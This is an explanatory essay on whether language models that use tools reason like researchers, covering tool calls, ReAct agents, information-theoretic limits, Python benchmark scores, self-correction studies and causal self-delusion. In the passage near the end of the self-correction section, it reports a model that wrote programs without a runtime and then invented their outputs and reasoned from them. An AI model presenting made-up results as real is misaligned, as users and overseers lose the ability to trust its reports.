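# Does acting through tools make a language model's reasoning like a researcher's?

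## How a language model comes to act, and what a difference in kind would be

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. On its own, it only continues text. Since the early 2020s, engineers have connected such models to search engines, program interpreters, databases and, more recently, laboratory equipment. A connected model can send a query, run a program or start an experiment, and then read a result it did not write. This resembles what a researcher does when she forms a hypothesis, tests it, reads the outcome and thinks again.

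People disagree about how closely a language model with tools resembles a researcher. Some hold that the two do the same sort of thing and differ only in skill. Others hold that they differ in a way that no number of tool calls will remove. Both positions depend on what happens when a model "uses a tool", which is simpler than the phrase suggests.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes

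$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

which is the probability that this token comes next, given everything before it. (The notation is that of *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a paper about learning how tools behave by using them.) Suppose the text so far is "Water boils at 100 degrees". The model might give "Celsius" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens; these numbers are invented. Software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A page-long answer takes several hundred such rounds.

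The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they normally stay the same while people use the model. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training as a long first phase on a large body of general text, followed by shorter phases that teach the model to follow instructions and give answers that people find acceptable. The context is the text that the model can currently read, which includes the prompt, its own output so far and any results from tools. A few worked examples in the context can be enough to get a model to do a new task, but as Plaat and colleagues point out, they don't change its weights. The examples therefore have no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include them.

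A model is generating unaided when nothing new enters its context after the prompt. Each token it writes then depends only on the prompt, the text it has already written, its weights and the random draws. This is true even when the model writes a long chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem step by step.

"Language model" has two senses. In the strict sense, Shanahan (2024) writes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, it is the function from tokens to probabilities, which "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". In everyday use, the name also covers the larger system, such as a chatbot. What is true of the function may be false of the system, so the fact that the function predicts tokens does not show that the system cannot do research. Shanahan also softened his earlier remark that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to"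 next-token prediction, saying he would now write "cast as".

Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, objects to the word "just". He compares a baseball model with a baking model. Both predict the next token, so that description cannot explain why the baseball model is good at naming the pitchers of 1970s no-hitters and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Likewise, a system that investigates well and one that investigates badly both predict tokens, so knowing that a system predicts tokens is not enough to tell which kind it is.

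### One tool call, step by step

The weather in Paris is the example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers from the company behind ChatGPT. The call goes like this:

1. The developer's software sends the model the user's question together with a description of a weather tool: its name, what it does and what input it takes.
2. The model writes a request for the tool, with "Paris" as the input. The request is text, and the model produces it one token at a time like any other text.
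3. Generation stops.
4. Ordinary software reads the request, picks out the name and the input, and runs the tool. The tool returns 25 degrees Celsius.
5. The software adds this result to the context and starts the model again. The model is now continuing a text that contains the temperature, and it writes that the weather in Paris today is 25°C.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The model receives the tool's description and the result, but not the tool's code. If the result is a temperature of 25, the text in the context is exactly the same whether a working thermometer measured it, a broken one happened to read 25, or someone typed in the number by hand.

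*Toolformer* (2023), an early design, trained a model on ordinary text with tool calls and their results inserted where they helped the model predict what came next. In use, the model generates text until it produces an arrow, which marks where a result belongs. Software then halts generation, calls the tool, inserts the result and lets generation continue. Later systems often skip the special training and describe the tools in the prompt, though companies still train models to use common tools. Anthropic reports that it has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, such as those for editing files.

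*OpaqueToolsBench* writes the result of a tool call as $r = e(\text{args})$, where $e$ is whatever the tool does and args is the input the model supplied. The tokens in $r$ come from the tool rather than from $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, and all later predictions depend on them.

### The agent cycle

One tool call seldom finishes a task. An agent is a language model that software runs in a repeated cycle of reasoning, tool call and result. This software, the scaffold, carries out the calls and controls when the cycle ends and what stays in the context. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's coding agent, the prompt grows as the conversation does, and an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Every model has a maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Beyond that limit, the scaffold has to drop some of the text, and the model can no longer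 read what was dropped.

A widely used form of the cycle comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, whose title is short for reasoning and acting. Wolfe, in *AI Agents from First Principles*, calls it one of the first general frameworks for solving complex problems with a language model agent. It starts from a standard picture. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and takes an action $a_t$, which depends on the context

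$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

or in words, the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Yao and colleagues add one thing to this picture: they count written language as an action. A sentence of reasoning, which they call a thought, changes nothing in the environment, and so no observation comes back. Its only effect is that the next context contains it. A thought works like a note that later steps can read.

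The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, with its weights frozen. The prompt contained a few complete examples written by people, with thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued in the same way. The shortened trace below is from a text game that simulates a household, where the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop.

| Kind of step | What enters the context | Source of the text |
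|---|---|---|
| Thought | A knife is likely to be in a cabinet, a drawer, on a countertop or in several other places. Check them one by one, cabinet 1 first. | Model |
| Action | Go to cabinet 1. | Model |
| Observation | Cabinet 1 holds a bowl. | Game |
| Actions and observations | Nine more stops: the other cabinets, the drawers, countertop 1. No knife in view. | Model and game, in turn |
| Action | Go to countertop 2. | Model |
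| Observation | Countertop 2 holds a cup, a knife, a plate and other things. | Game |
| Thought | That is a knife. The next step is to take it. | Model |

The model first guessed a cabinet, the game's reply contradicted the guess, and the model's later steps took the reply into account. This pattern invites the comparison with a researcher. But the full trace shows that six of the ten places the model tried before countertop 2 were closed cabinets and drawers, and it moved on without opening any of them, so the game never showed that they were empty.

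A trace that reads like human reasoning is also weak evidence about the process that produced it. People wrote the examples in the prompt, so the model had a human pattern to continue. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success to how similar those examples are to the new task, rather than to alternating thought and action.

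### Two comparisons

Yao and colleagues gave the same model the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, in three runs. When the model could write thoughts and search Wikipedia, it read that the film was from 2007 and rejected the claim. When it could write thoughts but not search, it wrote a question about whether the film was from 2010, answered yes, and accepted the claim. When it could search but not write thoughts, it looked the film up and still accepted the claim.

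These runs compare a model that has tools with the same model without them (and, in the last run, without written thoughts). This measures what the tools contribute, because the model and the question stay the same. A difference in the answers, if it holds up over many questions, must come from whatever the experimenters added or took away. But the runs don't include a researcher for comparison, so even a very large advantage for tools would leave open whether the agent works the way a researcher does.

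Comparing an agent with a researcher requires people working on the same problem with the same resources or, failing that, a good account of what researchers do. Whether the agent works like a researcher is a separate question from whether tools improve its results. A search engine might make a model that usually fails reliable, even though its method looks nothing like a person's. Or it might leave the score unchanged because the model already had the answer in its weights, even though the agent searched and checked much as a person would.

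It is fair to compare a language model without tools to a researcher without books or instruments, because she also has only what she remembers and what she can work out from it. A researcher with a laboratory should be compared to an agent, which can act through tools. Arguments on this subject often go wrong by comparing the model without tools to the researcher with a laboratory.

### What would count as a difference in kind

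A difference in kind is a feature that the researcher has and the agent would still lack however much its performance improved. A difference of degree shrinks as the agent improves. If agents solve half as many problems as researchers this year and nearly as many next year, the gap was one of degree. But suppose someone proves that a certain type of record, in any quantity, cannot determine the answer to a certain type of question. An agent with only those records could not answer the question, even if it became better at prediction.

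One clear case of an agent with the feature is enough to refute the claim that agents cannot have it, but a hundred failures do not establish the claim, since the next model may succeed. Anyone who asserts a difference in kind therefore needs evidence that agents lack the feature today and a reason why improvement could not change that.

The feature that separates researchers from agents also has to matter to research, as having blood does not. And it must be one that actual researchers have, because an agent that falls short of an ideal scientist may do so in the same ways people do. Researchers forget their own results, prefer tests that will probably confirm what they already think, and often work on questions a supervisor gave them.

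Finally, anyone who claims a difference in kind must specify which system they mean. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan considers a model inside a system that regularly consults a trustworthy website and corrects the model's predictions to match. He argues that the model itself "has no more access to the external world than it ever did". He may be right about the model alone, but that leaves open whether the whole system has such access. Some differences also depend on design choices. If developers freeze an agent's weights, the weights won't change however skilled the agent becomes, but the developers could unfreeze them. Frozen weights therefore separate a researcher only from agents designed that way, and most people who say that machines cannot do something mean more than that.

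### The candidate differences

A tool result is text that the model did not write, but tools differ in where the information in that text comes from. A search returns what other people have already written, and a calculator returns something that already followed from its input. An experiment can return a fact that nobody knew.

A difference in kind could lie in whether the system treats its own acts as its own. A person can learn about the weather by reading a barometer, but if she pushes the needle round with her finger, she knows that the reading is no longer evidence about the weather, because she caused it. A model's own commands appear in its context as text, just as a record of someone else's would. Plaat and colleagues cite a relevant definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

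One question is whether the model chooses informative tests, meaning tests whose possible outcomes would point to different conclusions. If a model looking for a knife walks up to a closed drawer and leaves without opening it, it can't learn whether the knife is inside. A researcher with little time or money has to find informative tests among many useless ones.

A model may run a good test and still fail to use the result. In the *Reign Over Me* run, the model was right to look up the film, but it then accepted the wrong date.

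A researcher brings what she learned from one experiment to her next project. An agent's findings sit in its context and disappear when the run ends unless somebody saves them. But Plaat and colleagues note that acting generates new data on which developers can train a model, and that some models that control robots already update their weights from sequences of action and feedback.

In the *ReAct* experiments, people set the questions and judged the answers. One question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the makers of the test recorded the answer. The agent found the current figure, which did not match the answer key. A researcher in that position can argue that the key is wrong, or decide that the question is not worth pursuing.

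The knife and the countertop existed only as words, which raises the question of whether physical contact with the world matters. *Talking About Large Language Models* argues that a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. Shanahan's human example, Alice, meets this demanding condition because she is an animal who uses language and lives in that world among other language users. He holds that a system built on a language model lacks these grounds. One can accept the condition and still doubt his conclusion, because much of what a researcher learns from her instruments also reaches her as numbers on a screen.

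## What a tool gives a model that its own text cannot

Suppose a knife is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, and a model has to name the right one. The only clue in the prompt is that the knife is in one of the four drawers on the left. If the model's weights contain no information about this kitchen, it will pick the right drawer one time in four, however much it writes.

Information theory makes this exact. Write $W$ for the fact in question, here the knife's position, and $H(W)$ for the uncertainty about it in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so eight drawers make three bits. The information that a text $Y$ carries about $W$ is the uncertainty it removes:

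$$I(W;Y) = H(W) - H(W \mid Y)$$

In unaided generation, the world affects the text only through the weights $\theta$ and the prompt $x$. The random draws that pick each token have nothing to do with the knife. Under these conditions a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, gives

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;\theta,x)$$

so the text cannot carry more information about the world than the weights and the prompt already do. In the kitchen the prompt removes one of the three bits, and no amount of reasoning can remove a second.

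This limit applies when neither the model's weights nor the prompt contains any trace of the needed fact. Models can answer many factual questions without tools because their training text contains a great deal of information about the world, and the weights retain some of it.

The same limit applies to a researcher working only from her memory, which corresponds to $\theta$, and the papers on her desk, which correspond to $x$, until she gets new information, for example by opening a drawer. So the inequality distinguishes reasoners by whether they can get new information, and both groups include people and models.

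### Mathematics without new observations

This may seem to prove too much, since mathematicians find things out while sitting at their desks. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several cases that classical information theory handles badly. Another is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at games by learning from the rules alone, with no human games. The rules and the training procedure are short, yet the trained network is large and plainly contains something useful.

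Shannon's theory, from which the inequality comes, ignores how much computation an observer needs. A theorem follows from its axioms, so an observer with unlimited time would already have it, and its proof would add zero bits. Real observers have limited time, so Finzi and colleagues define information relative to a time limit $T$. Among all programs that run within $T$, they take the one that minimizes its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The program's length measures the structure an observer with this much time can find, which they call epiplexity. The remaining bits measure what looks random to that observer. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules, an observer with unlimited time would just run the rules, but one with limited time does better to learn about the moving shapes that emerge, and so learns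 more structure than the rules contain.

None of this violates the inequality. The model can't compute where the knife is, because the knife's position doesn't follow from anything the model has. But a model, like a mathematician, can learn a lot by working out the consequences of the information it already has.

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of small open models on AIME 2025, an American contest for strong school students. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 94.2% of the problems without tools, while GPT-OSS-20B solved 86.7% with Python. TRICE-30B, which they had trained to use Python, achieved the best score, 99.2%, compared with 89.2% when it worked without Python. The problem setters already knew the answers, so the models' solutions added no new mathematics. The results still show that a model can work through long derivations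 in text alone, and that a tool helps even when there is nothing to observe.

### Tools that compute, retrieve and measure

That last point needs explaining, because a Python interpreter knows nothing about the world either. Just before a result $r$ arrives, the model has its weights and its context $c$, which includes the call it has just written. What the result adds about $W$ is

$$I(W; r \mid \theta, c)$$

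A calculator gives a model no new information, because the result follows from an input that is already in the context. It does save the model work, which matters a great deal to a system with limited time and space. A computing tool also passes on mistakes in its input. Cheng and colleagues show a model that worked through a counting problem without a tool and got $2420/32 = 75.625$, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. The model then made a single call to Python, with its own faulty assumptions written into the program. The program rounded down, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

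A search engine can add a lot, as it did when the *ReAct* agent looked up the date of *Reign Over Me*, but it can only return facts that somebody has already recorded. If $D$ stands for all the documents the search can reach, then $I(W; r \mid \theta, c, D)$ is zero, because the result is only a selection from $D$. Searching can still give a model facts that are new to it and bring together facts that nobody had compared.

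A measurement can make even that quantity positive. When a thermometer reads 25 degrees, the reading depends on the air around it and may not be recorded in any document. Agents that run laboratory equipment have measuring tools of this sort. Of these tools, only those that measure resemble an experiment, and only partly, because an experimenter usually also sets the conditions of the measurement.

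A tool's name doesn't settle which sort it is. A weather tool may read a live sensor or return yesterday's forecast. Python usually computes, but a program that times a task on a particular machine is measuring that machine. Opening a drawer in a text game is also a measurement, but only of the game's state.

### Lin and Xu's proof

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) say they give the first formal proof that tools expand what a language model can do. They compare a model that only writes text with the same model when it can also call a tool.

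A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it can in principle produce any text. Lin and Xu therefore set a threshold $\varepsilon$ and count only the texts that a system produces with at least that probability. They argue that the system with the tool can do everything the text-only system can, since it is free never to call the tool. To show that the tool adds something, they still need an example of what only the system with the tool can do.

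For this they use a random oracle, an imaginary black box. Given a new input, it returns a string of $m$ bits chosen completely at random, and it returns the same string whenever it gets that input again. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's output for some input. The system with the tool asks and reads the answer. The text-only system has to guess, and a guess is right with probability $2^{-m}$. If $p$ is the probability that the system with the tool produces the full solution, the text-only system produces it with probability

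$$q = p \cdot 2^{-m}$$

For $m = 20$, $2^{-m}$ is about one in a million. If the system with the tool succeeds half the time, the text-only system succeeds about once in two million tries. If we call a problem solvable when the success rate is above some threshold between these two values, only the system with the tool can solve it. Increasing $m$ can make the ratio between the two success rates as large as we like.

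The proof also bears on training. Lin and Xu use a theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues, which says that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can only shift probability among texts the model could already produce. A tool removes this limit because part of the text then comes from outside the model.

The argument is sound for the oracle, but it is weaker evidence about how models compare with researchers than it may seem. A person who can't query the oracle also has only a $2^{-m}$ chance of guessing correctly. The proof also needs $p$ to be reasonably large, so it assumes that the model sends the right query and uses the answer.

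The oracle also differs from Python, the tool that Lin and Xu went on to test. They present the oracle as an idealized version of hash functions such as SHA-256, which scramble an input into a fixed-length string. But SHA-256 is a public algorithm that a person could work through by hand, whereas the oracle's output cannot be derived from anything. In the formula above, querying the oracle adds $m$ bits, so it is like the thermometer rather than the calculator. The proof is therefore about tools whose output cannot be derived. In an appendix, Lin and Xu extend it informally to search engines, external memory and interactive environments, and it fits environments better than it fits Python.

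A model's ability to ignore a tool doesn't guarantee that it will do as well as it would without one. When Cheng and colleagues told Qwen3-30B-Thinking that Python was available on BeyondAIME, a harder set of contest problems, the model made almost no calls, yet its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0%.

### The token budget

Lin and Xu have a better argument for Python, based on length. In a few dozen tokens, a model can write a loop that checks ten million numbers one after another. Without running code, it would have to write out all ten million checks, and no context is long enough for that. The written-out checks get longer as the problem grows but the program doesn't, so for any token budget there is a problem size at which a method fits as a program but not as text.

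A text-only model that cannot fit a long calculation in its context may still get the answer by another method. For example, the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the sum of the numbers from one to ten million, 50,000,005,000,000, in a single line, so the model does not need to add them one at a time. Where no such shortcut exists, the model cannot get the answer, and neither can a mathematician without a computer. The limit is a matter of degree, because a longer context allows a longer calculation.

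A model's score can depend heavily on its token budget. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) allowed Qwen3-4B-Thinking about 16,000 tokens per answer, and it solved 46.4% of AIME 2025 without tools. Cheng and colleagues allowed the same model 80,000 tokens and got 82.5%. Other settings may have differed too, but a good part of what looked like inability was probably due to having too few tokens.

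### Tests with and without Python

Lin and Xu tested their claims on contest mathematics with Qwen3-8B. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A large $k$ shows whether a model can reach the answer at all, rather than how often it does. On AIME 2024, the version with Python scored 78.3% on a single attempt and 96.7% with 256 attempts, compared with 63.3% and 90.0% for text alone. Of 512 difficult olympiad-style problems, 15.4% were solvable in 256 attempts only with Python, and 1.8% only without it.

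They also tested whether Python helps only on problems that are mostly calculation. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how well a standard algorithm would suit each of the 512 problems. On the problems rated lowest, the version with Python still led by about nine percentage points at 256 attempts. Some of its solutions suggest why. In one, the model was asked for the largest constant with a certain property. It guessed $\sqrt{3}$ from a simple case, used Python to find the roots of several other equations and check whether any contradicted the guess, and then turned to an algebraic proof. This looks much like the way a mathematician tries out examples.

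But the comparison is probably unfair to the text-only model. Lin and Xu describe the tool version as trained with reinforcement learning and call the other one Qwen3 8B. Their text-only model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 51.8% on AIME 2025, close to the 64.2% and 52.1% that Li and colleagues measured for the original Qwen3-8B, before any extra training. Lin and Xu's text-only model therefore probably had no extra training either. If so, the gap between their two models reflects both the tool and the training.

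Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking both with and without Python. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 52.2% to 69.2% with text-only training, and to 73.5% with their own method for training with Python. Most of the improvement therefore came without any tool, and the remaining gap is little more than one of the contest's 30 problems. They also retrained the model with Lin and Xu's method. On AIME 2025, that version scored higher than the text-only version with one attempt per problem (63.9% to 61.5%) but lower with eight (78.0% to 84.1%). This is hard to reconcile with Lin and Xu's finding that the version with Python leads at every number of attempts.

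The cleanest comparison is between the same model weights with and without the tool, which is how Cheng and colleagues tested their TRICE models. The table gives single-attempt scores in percent.

| Study and model | Test | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Xu, Qwen3-8B, text side probably without extra training | AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, both sides trained | AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
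| Cheng and colleagues, TRICE-4B, same weights | AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues, TRICE-30B, same weights | AIME 2025 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues, TRICE-30B, same weights | APEX 2025, very hard olympiad problems | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The rise from 0.0 to 16.7 doesn't show a difference in kind, because the smaller TRICE-4B solved 5.6% of the same test without Python. On the other tests, bigger text-only models come close. On HMMT 2025, another contest, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored 90.8% without tools, while TRICE-30B scored 92.5% with Python. Python mostly helps these models work out consequences further and more reliably.

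### The error-accumulation argument

A different argument holds that unaided text must go wrong if it is long enough, whatever the model knows. The AI researcher Yann LeCun put it forward in a post in 2023, as Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, recount. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, then all $n$ tokens are right with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token answer is entirely right with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* (2025) calls this decline in accuracy with length a fundamental limitation of models that write one token after another. If that were true, an agent would need tools just to keep its own reasoning correct over long answers.

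The formula fails badly with these numbers. In the BeyondAIME runs where Qwen3-30B-Thinking had Python but almost never called it, its answers averaged about 17,000 tokens and 58% were correct. At 1% error per token, the chance of even one correct answer of that length would be around $10^{-75}$. The formula fits these results if the error rate is lowered to about one in 31,000 tokens, but then it no longer predicts failure at any particular length, and a better model fails later.

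The formula rests on the assumptions that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that nothing later repairs them. Arbuzov and colleagues attack the first two. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and they propose to treat these $k$ key tokens separately:

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

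If each token in a 500-token answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 0.7%. If only 45 key tokens have that error rate and the rest have a rate of 0.01%, the chance rises to 61% (both rates are invented). At 5,000 tokens with the same proportion of key tokens, it falls back to 0.7%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this drop by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, and perhaps stops growing. They haven't measured this, and they call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation".

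Failures can also become more likely when errors are not independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a model in which mistakes left in the context raise the chance of later ones. The failure rate at step $t$ is roughly $\bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the rate at a clean start and $c$ is how strongly earlier mistakes raise it. If both are 0.01, the failure rate rises from 1% at the first step to 2.7% at the hundredth. This model too is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

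So the dispute is about whether a model can correct its own errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never bring a text closer to the correct one. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) likewise holds that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. A model can't erase a token it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, much as researchers cross out lines in their notebooks. If only the final answer counts, an error corrected this way does no harm.

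### Finding one's own mistakes

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can correct their own errors without outside information. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again using the review. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

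GPT-3.5 changed right arithmetic answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong ones to right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) makes a similar claim in its title.

GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% when software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the answer was correct. But the score can't fall under that rule, because the model never revises a correct answer. The result shows the value of knowing when to stop, but little about the quality of the reviews.

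Huang and colleagues also improved accuracy without outside information. They had an earlier version of GPT-3.5 answer each arithmetic problem nine times and took the most common answer, which raised the score from 76.7% to 88.2%. This worked because wrong answers tended to differ from one another while right ones agreed. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but it can't help where the model lacks a fact and gives the same wrong answer each time.

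In the 2022 *ReAct* experiments, adding Wikipedia searches to reasoning raised the score on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, from 56.3% to 60.9%, but lowered it slightly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several articles, from 29.4% to 27.4%. Yao and colleagues also examined a sample of runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of those with searching. Mistakes in reasoning, however, rose from 16% of failures to 47%, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and searches. Another 23% of the failures with searching came from searches that returned nothing useful. The best results came from combining searches with a vote over text-only answers, which scored 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on FEVER.

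Those models are old, and nobody had trained them to check their work. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, are much stronger without outside help. In the text-only training by Li and colleagues, for example, outside feedback changed the model's weights during training, and the model received no corrections during the test.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking only on records of another model solving problems with Python, then tested it without Python. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It still wrote programs, but with nothing to run them, it made up the outputs and reasoned from those, often until it reached its length limit. Mixing text-only solutions into the training records raised the score to 49.0%.

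## Trained on other people's actions, then acting itself

The model that made up Python's outputs had learned from a solver that could run Python. Ordinary training has a similar weakness. People write about things they have seen, measured or heard, but leave out much of what they know. A language model learns to continue their text and later has to act without that knowledge. Passive training is learning from records of what others did and saw, without acting.

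Passive training might not produce anything like a researcher, for two reasons. The agent might misread its own actions, because every action in its training data was somebody else's. It might also never learn to experiment, because it has only read about experiments.

### Seeing a choice and making one

Suppose a farm's sprinkler runs mostly in the dry season. Someone who sees it running can guess the season, but someone who switches it on herself can't infer the season from the fact that it's on. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a sprinkler to explain this difference between conditioning and intervening. The observer conditions on the sprinkler, asking what is likely given that it is on. The person at the switch intervenes, which is written do(sprinkler on). Her action cuts the link from the season to the sprinkler, but the sprinkler still wets the pavement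 as it did before.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game in which an agent goes wrong by conditioning when it should intervene. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand.

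Write $\Theta$ for the box that holds the prize and $A$ for the box that someone opens. While the model only watches, conditioning works perfectly. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12} = 1$$

The 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert opens it when the prize isn't. The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize appearing, which is correct because this expert always opens the box with the prize.

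Then the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Its context now contains the same text as when the expert opened box 1. If the model conditions on that text, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. It would have given the same probability for box 2 if the model had picked that box, and the prediction will be wrong half the time.

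The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The model picked box 1 with some probability $q$, and $q$ is the same wherever the prize is, because the model didn't know. So

$$P(\Theta=1 \mid do(A=1)) = \frac{q \cdot \tfrac12}{q \cdot \tfrac12 + q \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac12$$

and the chance of finding the prize is also 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken certainty self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge connected the two, and nothing connects the model's random pick with the prize. In Ortega and colleagues' words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

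If box 1 turns out to hold a frog, an agent that treated its choice as an intervention concludes that the prize is in box 2. An agent that conditioned on its choice can't conclude anything, because its formula gives zero divided by zero. An expert who always knows where the prize is never finds a frog, so the records contain no such case. This failure may be the worse half of the problem for research, because researchers often learn most from results they had ruled out.

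People seem to have a mechanism for distinguishing their own acts from other events. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

An agent also needs to know what causes what. If the host puts the prize in whichever box the player opens, the choice does determine where the prize is, and the player is right to be certain of finding it there. Records showing only the choices and the boxes' contents could be identical in both games.

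### Why a failure can raise confidence

Over many rounds, self-delusion makes an agent repeat itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. The table shows what follows from these numbers after the imitator has played one machine once.

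| Result of one play | Chance that this machine is best, if the agent conditions on its choice | The same, if it treats the choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | 82% | 43% |
| It doesn't pay | 33% | 8% |

An agent that conditions on its own choices as if an expert had made them becomes more confident in a machine after playing it and seeing it fail. The failure divides the odds that the machine is the best one by three, but the choice multiplies them by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to play the best machine as any particular other one.

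Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for twenty rounds. One of the agents that conditioned on their own choices played machine 3 in nineteen rounds, though that machine paid out only five times. Another settled mostly on machine 2, and the third found the best machine. All three agents that treated their choices as interventions tried several machines and by the end mostly played the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the two methods differed.

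### When the error disappears

If the model can see where the prize is before it chooses, its choice adds no information about the location, so conditioning and intervening give the same result. The results are nearly the same when other observations reveal the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be like this, and in such tasks the error does little harm.

Language models can go wrong when their context lacks important information. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model learned from text by people who usually knew an author's name when they wrote it, so once "Maxwell" is in its context, it may continue as if someone had looked the name up.

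One remedy, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, needs an expert present during training. The model makes its own choice and continues from there, while the expert shows what the right choice would have been. Training moves the model towards the expert's choice.

Stored records can't, in general, replace the expert. If the expert in a record opened box 1 and the model, practising on that record, picks box 2, the record can't show what would have happened next. Another record in which the expert opened box 2 won't help, because the prize was somewhere else that time. More records of the same kind don't solve the problem, even if they include every possible sequence of events.

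This limit comes closer to a difference in kind between models and researchers than anything about calculators or token budgets. But it applies only when an agent learns solely from records of experts who knew something the records omit, and doesn't get the missing information any other way.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, ask whether an agent could learn to be a scientist just by reading a textbook of past experiments. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of interventions, argues that a system which only fits observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions or experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data from an experiment still show the effects of an intervention, even when the reader didn't run the experiment.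 Many people on the internet describe something they changed, report what happened and explain why.

The argument divides a task into two stages. In the first, the expert explores by setting each variable in turn and watching what changes. Because this routine is fixed, an imitator can copy it even in a system that is new to it. Afterward, the imitator's context holds the results of its own experiments, which are enough to work out what causes what. In the second stage, the expert uses this knowledge to reach a goal. The imitator now has to predict what an expert would do given information they both have, and passive training can teach that. The argument shows only that success is possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network will interpret new results correctly.

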